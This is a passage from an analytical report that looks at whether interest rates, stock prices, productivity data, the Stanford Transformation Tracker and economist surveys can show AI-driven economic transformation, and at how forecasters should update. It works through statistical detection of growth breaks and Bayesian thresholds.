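Interest rates depend on many things besides AI. Andrews and Farboodi reduce this problem by measuring how bond yields change around the release of important AI models. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is due, so yields fall when prices rise. An early version of the study covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, and the July 2026 version covers 30, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The models come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

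Yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds fell. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. They should have risen if investors thought that better AI meant faster growth.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For a window of three weeks on each side of a release, the chance of such a large change was about 4%, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. For six weeks on each side, it was 13%, which is too high to rule out luck.

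They also classed a release as good news about AI progress if the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases with good news but didn't change significantly around the 13 with bad news. The bad news may have been too mild to raise yields. Around those 13 releases, Metaculus forecasters still raised the probability of human-level AI by 2040, by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

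The result has some weaknesses. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Yields also began to fall two or three weeks before the releases. This might be because outsiders often get early access to new models, or because of another event that tends to coincide with releases. Andrews and Farboodi tested several candidates, including Federal Reserve meetings and inflation and jobs reports, and the declines around good news remained significant for long-term bonds.

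#### Why better AI might lower yields

In the simple model, a lower rate means investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity. With $\theta = 2$, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth. It is hard to believe that AI progress made investors so pessimistic, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

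AI might make the economy richer and many savers poorer. Suppose a typical saver, again with $\rho = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, sees a 20% chance that their consumption will grow 10% a year for ten years, a 20% chance that AI will take their job and their consumption will shrink 5% a year, and otherwise growth of 2%. Their average expected growth is 2.2%, slightly more than without AI. But they are willing to lend for ten years at 1.1%, because the savings would be so valuable if they lost their job. (These probabilities are invented.)

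In a model by Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero because AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). If the model is right, interest rates could be low even when investors fully expect a growth explosion.

Ricardo Caballero suggests instead that AI makes wealthy people wealthier and that they save much of the gain, which pushes rates down even if everyone expects to consume more. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that falling yields are bad news about growth. Their alternative, as Andrews and Farboodi summarize it, is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US government default should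 have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price.

According to Andrews and Farboodi, Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fall around the release of closed models, which only their developer can run, but rise around the release of open models, which anyone can download. This fits the idea that investors care about who will get the gains from AI, since open models might spread them more widely. But there have been few open releases, and other explanations are possible.

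The study is reasonable evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but it is poor evidence about whether they expect explosive growth, because the meaning of a falling yield depends on which explanation is correct. It also weakens Chow and colleagues' argument. If good news about AI can lower rates, low rates don't show that investors expect little from AI.

### Stock prices

High prices for AI companies' shares might seem to be a more direct sign that investors expect a transformation. Chow and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Shares are worthless if AI kills everyone, a government might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, and the company that builds it might not be on the stock market at all. Faster growth also raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy forever, the price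 of a share divided by its annual dividend is

$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{r - g} = \frac{1}{\rho + (\theta - 1)g}$$

With $\rho$ at 1% and $\theta$ at 2, shares are worth 33 times their dividends when expected growth is 2%, but only 17 times when it is 5%. With $\theta = 1$, growth doesn't affect this ratio, and with $\theta$ below 1, faster growth raises it. Economists disagree about the value of $\theta$, so higher expected growth could raise or lower the stock market as a whole.

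Shares in AI companies could also rise relative to others because investors buy them as insurance against losing their income to AI, as Chen (2026) describes in *Hedging the Singularity*. In the paper's example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but cuts the typical household's consumption by 25%. AI stocks pay more in that case, which makes them valuable to investors. With a 1% annual chance of such an event, their price relative to dividends is roughly double that of other stocks. An AI system generated all of the paper except the preface, where Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, warns that a proposition about whether people would block AI development is incorrect as written. The insurance argument doesn't depend on that proposition.

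High AI share prices could reflect hope, fear, or the expectation of ordinary profits from an ordinary new technology. Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia moved in a consistent way around the 30 model releases.

### Real yields in 2026

On March 31, 2026, Halperin put the US 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab counted the ten-year rate as "mild evidence" of transformation.

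Halperin thinks long-term rates have risen by about 3.5 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the effort to control inflation. He adds that borrowing by AI companies is probably pushing rates up too. Meta, for example, sold about $27 billion of bonds to pay for data centers. Such borrowing raises rates whether or not the investment succeeds, and even if lenders don't believe in transformative AI. Government borrowing can have the same effect, because governments and companies compete for the same savings.

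These causes should have different effects. The effort to control inflation should raise short-term rates most and have little effect on real rates decades ahead. Heavy investment should raise rates while companies are borrowing, and the effect should fade if the boom ends. If people expect to become much richer, they should also be saving less. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the bond manager PIMCO, argues that AI may also lower rates by making people save more as a precaution and by improving expectations about government finances. The rate combines all of these forces, so we can't tell from its level how large each one is.

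The level of interest rates still limits what investors could believe, as long as the simple model is roughly right. If the 30-year rate would have been 2% without AI, the extra 0.75 points is about as much as a 20% chance of transformation by the mid-2050s could add, so the rate can't rule out that investors expect such a chance. A more confident forecast should noticeably raise rates. With $\rho = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, an even chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% in 2032 would raise the ten-year rate by about 4 points.

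Halperin thinks interest rates would certainly rise a lot if investors expected growth of more than 10%, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect from rates. He considers a rapid acceleration in growth possible in the long run, but thinks investors are betting against one in the next five, ten or perhaps twenty years.

### Whether investors would know

Many people in the AI industry expect a transformation soon, and Halperin notes that they are moving tens of billions of dollars on that belief. But they may have little influence on the price of government bonds. Pension funds, banks and foreign governments buy these bonds for safety, and most of their managers have no special knowledge of AI. If only a few traders expect a transformation soon, the price mainly reflects what everyone else expects.

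The usual reply is that a few well-informed traders are enough to correct prices, because they can profit from the mistake until it disappears. Someone who expects rates to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them and buy them back later for less. This trade can make money once other investors start expecting transformative AI, even if it hasn't arrived yet. If the yield on a 30-year bond with a single payment at the end rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 26%.

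But the bet is expensive to hold. The trader pays interest on the borrowed bonds and may have to provide more money whenever their price rises, so someone who is right about AI in 2035 could run out of money in 2029. A profit also wouldn't prove much about AI. Anyone who bet against long-term bonds in 2020 because of AI would have made a great deal of money by 2026, mostly because of inflation and the response to it.

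Traders who bet on transformative AI may make their profits too late to benefit from them, since they couldn't spend the money after extinction and wouldn't need it if AI brought unlimited abundance. In the simple model this doesn't matter, because people who expect either outcome can borrow and spend now, which raises rates without anyone making a bet. In practice, most people can borrow only a few times their income, so a large part of the population would have to borrow this way to raise rates much. Traders can also benefit if other investors come to agree with them several years before the event, but not if this happens only in the last few weeks.

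These objections show that prices could stay wrong about AI for years even if some investors knew better, but not that prices actually are wrong. Interest rates are evidence of what investors believe, which is evidence about AI only to the extent that investors are well informed.

How much a forecast should move depends on how likely investors would be to see transformative AI coming. Suppose that ordinary interest rates have a probability of 95% if it is not coming within ten years. If it is coming, and there is a 90% chance that investors would already have noticed and pushed rates well above normal, ordinary rates have a probability of 10%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.11, which is strong evidence against the forecast. If the chance that they would have noticed is only 30%, the ratio is 0.74, and a forecaster who started at even odds should end at about 42%. (These probabilities are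 invented too.)

Investors see the same growth and productivity figures as forecasters. If interest rates are normal partly because those figures are normal, a forecaster who treats them as independent evidence counts some of it twice. Interest rates add the most information when investors know something that isn't yet in the output data, such as how quickly their own companies are replacing workers with AI.

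## Telling a break from noise

American labor productivity fell 1.6% in 2022 and rose 3.0% in 2024, but few people would attribute that swing to changes in technology. All the series that growth tests use vary like this for ordinary reasons. To recognize a growth break, a forecaster has to know how large a change must be, and how long it must last, before ordinary variation is unlikely to explain it.

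### How many years a test needs

Suppose trend growth rises by $\delta$ percentage points at a known date, while annual growth varies around the trend with a standard deviation of $s$. Good and bad years partly cancel, so average growth over $n$ years has a smaller standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$.

A test has a false alarm rate, the chance that it reports a change that hasn't happened, and a power, the chance that it detects one that has. To keep false alarms to 5%, the new average must beat the old trend by $1.645\,s/\sqrt{n}$. For the average to pass that mark 80% of the time, the true rise must be larger still, by another $0.842\,s/\sqrt{n}$. Setting $\delta$ equal to the sum of the two and solving for $n$ gives

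$$n = (1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2} \approx 6.2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

A reasonable value for $s$ is 1.5 points. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, report that the standard deviation of American productivity growth was about as large as the trend shifts of the early 1970s and mid-1990s, roughly 1.5 points each. Recent official figures give values on both sides of 1.5. The five annual figures for 2021–2025 have a standard deviation of 1.8, which the pandemic rebound inflates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten quarterly figures for the business sector from early 2024 to mid-2026 imply about 1.0 for a full year if quarters are independent.

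| Rise in annual growth | Years needed if $s$ = 1.0 | If $s$ = 1.5 | If $s$ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 39 | 87 | 125 |
| 0.7 points | 13 | 28 | 41 |
| 1.5 points | 2.7 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 3.4 points | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The first two rows are the increases in TFP growth and labor productivity growth since 2019, compared with 2007–2019. A rise of 3.4 percentage points would take growth from 2% to 5.4%, the rate GDP growth reaches by the start of 2030 in the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues. A rise half as large takes four times as long to detect, so a transformation can show up in productivity data quickly, but confirming a modest improvement may take a generation.

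The rise in labor productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% has lasted less than seven years. If $s$, the standard deviation of annual growth, is 1.5 points, an average at least this high would occur about 11% of the time even if the trend were still 1.5%. The rise is then not significant at the usual 5% level, but a test on so few years had only a one-in-three chance of detecting a true rise of 0.7 points. If $s$ is 1.0, the same average would occur by chance only 3% of the time, and the rise would be significant. The result therefore depends on whether the large swings of the pandemic years should count as normal variation.

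### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the old trend as known, but economists have to estimate it from data that are just as noisy. If they estimate it from the twelve years 2007–2019, the 11% chance becomes 17%. They also could not detect a rise of 0.7 points with 80% power, however much later data they collected, because twelve years of data leave the old trend too uncertain. The smallest rise they could detect with that power would be about 1.1 points. A longer baseline reduces the uncertainty, but the rise nearly disappears when measured against the average since 1947.

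It also assumes that each year's growth is independent of the last. If good years tend to follow good years (positive serial correlation), ten years of data contain less information than ten independent years would. In the simplest case, where the correlation between neighboring years is $r$ and fades steadily as years get further apart, the wait grows by a factor of roughly $(1+r)/(1-r)$. A correlation of 0.3 lengthens the wait from 28 years to 53. An economist who ignored this correlation would also raise false alarms 11% of the time instead of 5%.

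Canadian data suggest a milder problem. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) reports a standard deviation of 1.10 points for growth over four quarters and 0.62 points for average growth over sixteen. If growth were independent from year to year, the second figure would be 0.55. The difference lengthens the wait to detect a break by about 25%, and some of it probably comes from real changes in trend.

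The remaining assumptions are that growth varies about as much after the change as before, that its ups and downs follow a bell curve, and that the economist knows when the change happened.

### Looking for a break at an unknown date

Usually nobody knows the date of a break in advance. Someone who picks the start of a run of good years as the break date will find breaks even in random data, which also contain such runs. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) reviews tests that avoid this mistake. The economist compares growth before and after every possible date and keeps the largest difference. Since pure noise also has a largest difference, the test uses a higher threshold than it would for a date chosen in advance. The date with the best fit then serves as an estimate of the break date.

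These tests work badly near the end of the data, where they would be most useful for detecting a recent change in growth. Economists therefore usually don't test for breaks in the first or last 15% of the sample. With quarterly data that begin in 1947, this rule rules out testing for a break at the release of ChatGPT until about 2036. Starting the data later brings that date forward but makes the baseline less certain.

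Even large changes can be hard to confirm. Edge and colleagues tested for a break in American nonfarm productivity growth from 1948 to 2003, when trend growth halved from about 3% and then recovered. If there had been no break, the probability of a result as strong as theirs was about 10%, or about 1% when they included farms. Their test allowed for only one break, so the recovery partly hid the slowdown.

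Van Norden used a newer test that can handle recent dates. It compares the size of the latest surprises in growth with that of earlier ones, so an increase in volatility can look like a break. In simulations for Canada, the test detected a lasting change of 0.7 points within five years about half the time, and one of 1.4 points within two years slightly more than half the time. The simple formula gives similar times, 6.7 and 1.7 years, with Canada's smaller standard deviation and 50% power.

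Van Norden then repeated the test on the data as they stood in each quarter from 1990 to 2009. Most of the apparent breaks turned up during recessions and disappeared soon afterwards. Strong evidence of a break in 1999 lasted until May 2002, when a revision of GDP eliminated it. Because he had run hundreds of tests, some false alarms were inevitable. When he used a version of the test that allows for an unknown break date, significant evidence remained in only two periods, the start of 2001 and the end of 2008.

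#### Regime-switching models

A regime-switching model assumes that the economy alternates between a few states, such as high and low trend growth. It estimates the probability of each state from how well recent data fit it. James Kahn and Robert Rich built one that combines productivity with several related series, because a change in trend should show up in all of them while much of the noise should not. According to Van Norden, they dated the start of the 1990s acceleration to 1997 and calculated that the model would have detected it within about six quarters.

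The model is this fast because it makes a strong assumption, that any new trend must resemble an old one. Its high-growth state describes growth like that of the 1960s. If AI raised growth to 10%, the model would quickly switch to that state, but it would do the same for a repeat of the dot-com boom.

The model's probabilities are also unstable. In September 2006, its estimate of the chance that the economy had been in the low-growth state early that year was well under 10%. By December 2008, the estimate for that same period was well over 95%, and fifteen months later it was below 60%.

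### How late economists recognized earlier breaks

Economists now generally date the 1990s productivity acceleration to the middle of the decade. Edge and colleagues collected the estimates of long-run productivity growth that experts published early each year.

| Published early in | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
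| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The estimates fell slightly after the acceleration began, and most of their later rise came in 2000. In 1997, the economist Alan Blinder still put the trend at 1.1%, the average of the previous 23 years. So economists took about four or five years to recognize a change as large as the usual year-to-year variation, compared with the six years given by the formula.

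The slowdown of the 1970s took longer to recognize. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated trend growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977, and lowered its estimate to 1.5% only in 1979.

Economists were late again in recognizing the slowdown of the 2000s. In February 2004, the Survey of Professional Forecasters put long-run growth at 2.6%, its highest figure in ten years, just as the computer boom was ending. Kahn and Rich's model still showed high growth in September 2006 and did not show a slowdown with any confidence until more than two years later.

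Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the experts' forecasts very well:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + 0.115 \times (\text{latest growth} - \text{old estimate})$$

The rule is a form of the Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a slowly changing trend from noise. Each year, it moves the estimate about a ninth of the way toward the latest figure. After a lasting change in growth, the estimate takes almost six years to get halfway to the new rate. Someone who put trend growth at 1.5% at the end of 2019, and had seen 2.2% a year since, would now put it at about 1.9%.

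The right step size is very uncertain. One study that Edge and colleagues cite could not rule out a step of zero, which would mean the trend never changes. The rule also suits only modest shifts. If growth jumped from 2% to 10%, the estimate would be only 2.9% after a year, and economists would abandon the rule long before the estimate caught up.

These delays weaken claims that growth has not changed. In early 1999, an economist using the official estimates could have reported no clear break, even though one had begun more than three years earlier. A similar report in 2026 is good evidence against a rise of several percentage points, but a one-point rise that began in 2024 could easily have escaped notice.

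### Why first estimates should not settle a test

The noise in the published figures includes errors that statisticians later correct. On August 6, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that nonfarm productivity had grown at an annual rate of 1.4% in the second quarter, and its second estimate, on September 3, was the same. On November 5, it raised the figure to 2.1% because output had grown faster than it first thought, as The Tribune reports. Anyone who had used either of the first two estimates to settle a bet on whether productivity growth would reach 2% would have settled it incorrectly.

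The same thing had happened a few months earlier. In January, The Business Times reported that growth for the third quarter of 2025 was unrevised at 4.9%, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics later changed it to 5.2%. Figures can also be revised down. In March, the Bureau put nonfarm business growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. By September, its figure for the same quarter was 1.6% for the whole business sector, which differs only by including farms.

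Averages over several years are steadier, but the change being tested for is also small. In January 2026, The Productivity Institute, a British research organization, put average growth since late 2019 at 2.0% a year. By September the figure was 2.1%, and by November it was 2.2%, partly because of new quarters of data and partly because of revisions. The gap between this average and the old trend of 1.5% therefore widened from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, which cuts the time needed to confirm the change from 56 years to 28.

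Revisions also continue for much longer than a year. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) compared 408 successive versions of the American data on output per hour and 32 of the data on TFP. Changes made more than five years after the first release were at least about 60% as large as the normal variation in productivity growth. Productivity is especially prone to revision because statisticians calculate it from output and inputs, so it picks up errors in both.

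Goto and colleagues found that later growth changes estimates of the trend even more than data revisions do. A good year might be the start of a faster trend or a temporary recovery, and the following years help to show which. The Congressional Budget Office originally estimated that underlying TFP growth in 2010 was 1.2%. In 2021, it raised that estimate to about 3.0%, although the official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 had stayed near 3%. The office now attributed less of that growth to a temporary rebound from the recession.

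In Goto and colleagues' statistical model, the best estimate of the trend gives first releases relatively little weight and relies more on figures published at least a year later. A growth test can likewise specify in advance which release it will use. A test due at the end of 2027, for example, might use the figures published in late 2028. The delay is a drawback if the forecast is about 2029, but a change of several percentage points would be visible despite any normal revision.

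### How the Stanford tracker works

Erik Brynjolfsson, Connacher Murphy and Philip Trammell at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab run the Transformation Tracker, the most systematic attempt to separate AI's effects from noise. They first called it the Takeoff Tracker and had renamed it by July 2026.

They started with the six indicators in Nordhaus's 2021 article and kept productivity growth, the capital share and information capital's share of the capital stock. They dropped the elasticity of substitution because it is hard to track, and the capital-output ratio because it is ambiguous. They also left out productivity growth that official statistics miss, because nobody regularly publishes estimates of it, but they plan to add estimates from the lab's project on measuring the benefits of free goods.

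The three indicators they kept supply five of the tracker's twelve series, because the tracker measures information capital in three ways. The other seven series are new:

- growth in total output and in labor productivity
- the ten-year real interest rate
- two network-adjusted capital shares, one for electronics and one for the industry with the highest share
- growth in energy consumption and in electricity generation

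For each series, the researchers estimate what it would probably look like today if nothing unusual had happened:

1. They arrange the series so that an increase points toward transformation. They convert each share to the logarithm of the share divided by the remainder, so that a simulation can't produce a share above 100%.
2. They fit a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, and measure how strongly deviations from the trend persist from one period to the next. This deals with serial correlation.
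3. They generate an artificial history from the fitted trend and fit the trend again to that history. By doing this many times, they allow for the possibility that the original estimate was off.
4. From each refitted trend, they simulate the years after 2019, but hold the trend flat at its 2010 level.
5. They compare the average of the latest year of real data with the simulated averages.

A result at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against transformation, and anything between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

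| Rating on July 1, 2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rate; information equipment's share of equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output; TFP; labor productivity; both network-adjusted capital shares; energy consumption |
| Contradictory | None |

In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June edition, which had seven neutral ratings, Trammell wrote that there was still little sign of a rapid wave of automation in the macroeconomic data. By July, only the rating for the real interest rate had changed, from neutral to mild. The written comment, that rates were elevated but not decisively outside the historical range, stayed the same. The rating of a series close to a cut-off can change without much happening in the economy.

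### Twelve chances of a false alarm

If nothing has changed, each series still has a 5% chance of a strong rating. With twelve independent series, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

A single strong rating would therefore mean very little. The July results are more unusual. Under the same assumptions, two or more strong ratings would occur about 12% of the time, and six or more mild or strong ratings only 2% of the time.

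But the series are not independent. Output and labor productivity rise together, electricity is part of energy use, and a boom in software spending can affect all three measures of information capital. As an extreme example, suppose the twelve series formed four groups of three, and the series within a group always received the same rating. The chance of at least one strong rating would fall to 19%, but the chance of six or more ratings of mild or strong would rise from 2% to 18%. Because correlation makes clusters of false alarms more likely, counting the ratings exaggerates how much evidence there is.

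The tracker could handle this by simulating all twelve series together, with their past correlations, and reporting how often chance alone produces a set of ratings like July's. A cruder solution is to require the 99.6th percentile for a strong rating, which keeps the chance of any false strong rating among twelve independent series to 5%. That would roughly double the time it takes to detect a real change in any one series. A forecaster who cares mainly about one series can avoid this delay by choosing it before looking at the ratings.

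### What the 2010 baseline does

Both strong ratings went to series that, in the lab's words, continue a "historical upward trend without signs of abatement." The 2010 baseline makes this possible. For example, a share that has risen by a quarter of a point every year since 1997, with ordinary fluctuations of about one point, would be four points above its 2010 level by 2026. That is far beyond the simulated range, so the share would earn a strong rating, even though someone in 2019 would have predicted the same level. If the simulations had continued the old trend, the rating would be neutral.

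The researchers give two reasons for choosing the 2010 baseline. First, some series were falling before 2019, as productivity growth was after the computer boom. If the simulations continued that decline, even mediocre growth in 2026 would look impressively high. With the 2010 baseline, such a series must recover to a higher level before it counts as evidence. Second, they want a lasting trend, or a gain that built up from 2010 to 2019 and has since held, to count as evidence in itself.

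The first reason is persuasive. A straight line fitted to 1997–2019 passes through the average of those years in mid-2008, so the 2010 level is close to the period's average. Comparing growth in 2026 with a normal year from that period is a sensible test, and stricter than comparing it with the weak 2010s.

Whether the second reason applies depends on the claim being tested. Nordhaus expected computers to replace labor gradually over many decades, so a capital share that keeps rising is what his theory predicts. But a trend that began around 2001 is little evidence that AI has changed the economy since 2022, because it would probably have continued anyway. To test for that change, the simulations should extend the old trend, at least for the shares. Publishing both versions would show which ratings depend on this choice.

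The tracker's one-year window is a more serious limitation for modest changes in growth. Suppose productivity growth normally averages 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A strong rating then requires a year of about 4.5% growth, and a mild one about 3.3%. If trend growth rose by 0.7 points, the series would get a strong rating in only about 12% of years. More years of data would not raise that chance, because each rating uses only the latest year. If trend growth rose by 3.4 points, the series would get a strong rating in 73% of years. Neutral ratings for output and productivity are therefore evidence against a growth explosion already under way, but they would also be the normal result if AI had only brought back the growth rates of the computer boom.

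## Setting thresholds for confirming and refuting

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab fixes its cut-offs in advance, but it has no rule for combining twelve ratings into one verdict, or for turning a verdict into a changed forecast. Forecasters have to add that step themselves. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that AI able to do most cognitive work will exist by the end of 2030, and the United States then has no growth break by the end of 2028. Suppose also that the probability of this result was 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.99 if it is false. (These probabilities are illustrative, like all those below that have no named source.) The odds of the claim become

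$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.90}{0.99}\approx 0.39$$

which is a probability of 28%. Ordinary growth through 2028 would lower this forecast by only two points. The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs.

| Probability of no break if the claim is true | Probability of no break if it is false | Confidence after no break | Confidence after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 28% | 81% |
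| 0.5 | 0.99 | 18% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 29% | 46% |

In the first row, a break would raise confidence by 51 points, far more than the absence of a break would lower it, because the overall probability of a break is only 3.7%. The forecaster's possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 30%, since someone who expected to end up higher or lower should already have moved. A small, very likely fall therefore balances the large, unlikely rise.

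The asymmetry reverses when the forecaster expects the test to come out positive. Suppose the test requires only that growth pass 3% in any of the next three years, which has a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Passing raises confidence in the claim from 30% to 40%, while failing lowers it to 5%.

The third row shows how much the weight of a positive result depends on the false alarm rate. If ordinary booms produce an apparent break 5% of the time instead of 1%, the same break raises confidence only to 46%.

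The likelihood ratio needed to confirm or refute a claim is the target odds divided by the starting odds. If "confirmed" means above 90% and "refuted" means below 5%, a claim that starts at 30% needs a ratio of at least 21 to be confirmed and at most 0.12 to be refuted. Growth breaks almost never happen without transformative AI, so the absence of one by a given date can refute this claim only if the claim, if true, would make a break by that date at least 88% likely. A forecast about what AI can do in 2030 does not make a break by 2028 nearly that likely.

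### Where the probabilities come from

A forecaster can calculate the 0.9 from a view about delays. Suppose the claim is true and AI is equally likely to become able to do most cognitive work in 2027, 2028, 2029 or 2030. Suppose growth has a 10% chance of breaking in that same year and a 30% chance of having broken by the end of the next. The chance of a break by the end of 2028 is then

$$0.25\times 0.30 + 0.25\times 0.10 = 0.10$$

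If growth always broke from its trend in the same year that AI gained the ability to cause the break, the chance would be 0.5. Someone whose confidence falls to 18% is therefore assuming no delay between ability and effect. A larger fall would require weaker AI to break the trend first, as Christiano expects.

Growth models can help estimate the size of the effect, but only for the kind of automation they describe. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. AI that does most cognitive work is somewhere between the two, because people would still do much of the physical work. Past growth is the natural source for the false alarm rate. Surveys can supply both probabilities, provided they ask how growth would change if AI became very capable.

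### What economists expect

The most detailed survey of this kind is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

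Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can assist in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but nobody has to be using it yet. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

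The table shows median forecasts of average annual growth in the United States. It combines AI company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts."

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
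| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The figures for 2025–29 understate what participants think rapid progress would do, because that period ends a year before the deadline for the progress. The later figures avoid this problem, but even 15 to 19 years after AI surpasses people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, notes that the United States last grew faster than that over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as a limit on growth. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips, and some doubted that any developed country could sustain double-digit growth.

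These answers can be turned into likelihoods. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 into one distribution. Overall, it gives a 25% chance that growth averages more than 3.4% and a 10% chance that it averages more than 4.6%. With rapid progress, the corresponding figures are 4.7% and 6.4%. Interpolating between the published points, and removing the 14% weight on rapid progress from the overall distribution, gives these rough values:

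| Average growth, 2025–29 | Probability with rapid progress | Probability without it | Confidence in rapid progress (from 14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 22% | 4% | about 45% |
| 5% or less | 78% | 96% | 12% |
| Above 3.5% | 48% | 20% | 28% |
| 3.5% or less | 52% | 80% | 10% |

Someone who shares the economists' views expects fairly ordinary growth even if AI is advancing, so they should hardly change their mind about AI's abilities if growth stays below 5% to the end of the decade.

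Karger and colleagues also asked why forecasts differ, and conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. In the survey, differences in how much growth economists expect within a given scenario make up 16.1% of the total variance in their 2030 forecasts, while differences over which scenario will happen make up 0.3%. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. By contrast, Cunningham had concluded that people largely agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve.

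Economists disagree a great deal about AI's abilities, and the middle half of them put the chance of slow progress anywhere between 17% and 60%. The 0.3% is small despite this disagreement because most of them think AI progress would change growth by only about a percentage point. The same disagreement would have a much larger effect on growth forecasts among people who expect capable AI to bring 20% growth.

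The survey has limits too. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and their final sample was 121. The survey screen displayed past growth prominently, which may have kept answers close to it. Participants may also have imagined different kinds of AI under the same scenario, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics, though their written explanations suggest this was not common.

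### Forecasters who expect much faster growth

Other forecasts are far outside the economists' range. Cunningham lists one by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives about 60% odds to an AI-driven acceleration with growth well above 10%, and perhaps above 100%. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* concludes that it is hard to justify high confidence either that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain.

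These forecasters should learn more than the economists from the same data. Suppose a forecaster and an economist both start with a 30% chance that AI can do most cognitive work by 2030. The forecaster thinks such AI would have a 60% chance of pushing growth above 10% by the end of 2032, and the economist thinks 2%. If growth doesn't exceed 10% by then, the forecaster should lower the 30% to about 15%, while the economist should stay very close to 30%.

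Researchers can also expect a transformation without expecting to see it in current data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by sixteen Nobel laureates and other researchers that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Brynjolfsson, one of the organizers, also runs the tracker that twelve days earlier had found no decisive evidence of a transformation.

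### Comparing thresholds

A low threshold gives more warning, but ordinary booms often cross it. The table compares four thresholds for GDP growth over a single year. The false alarm rates assume that normal growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The misses are based on the growth rates reached by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' substantial and extreme scenarios. The last two columns show how much warning each threshold would give before growth reaches 30%, if the part of growth above 2% doubles every year or every two years. These warning times allow for collecting a full year of data and three more months for publication.

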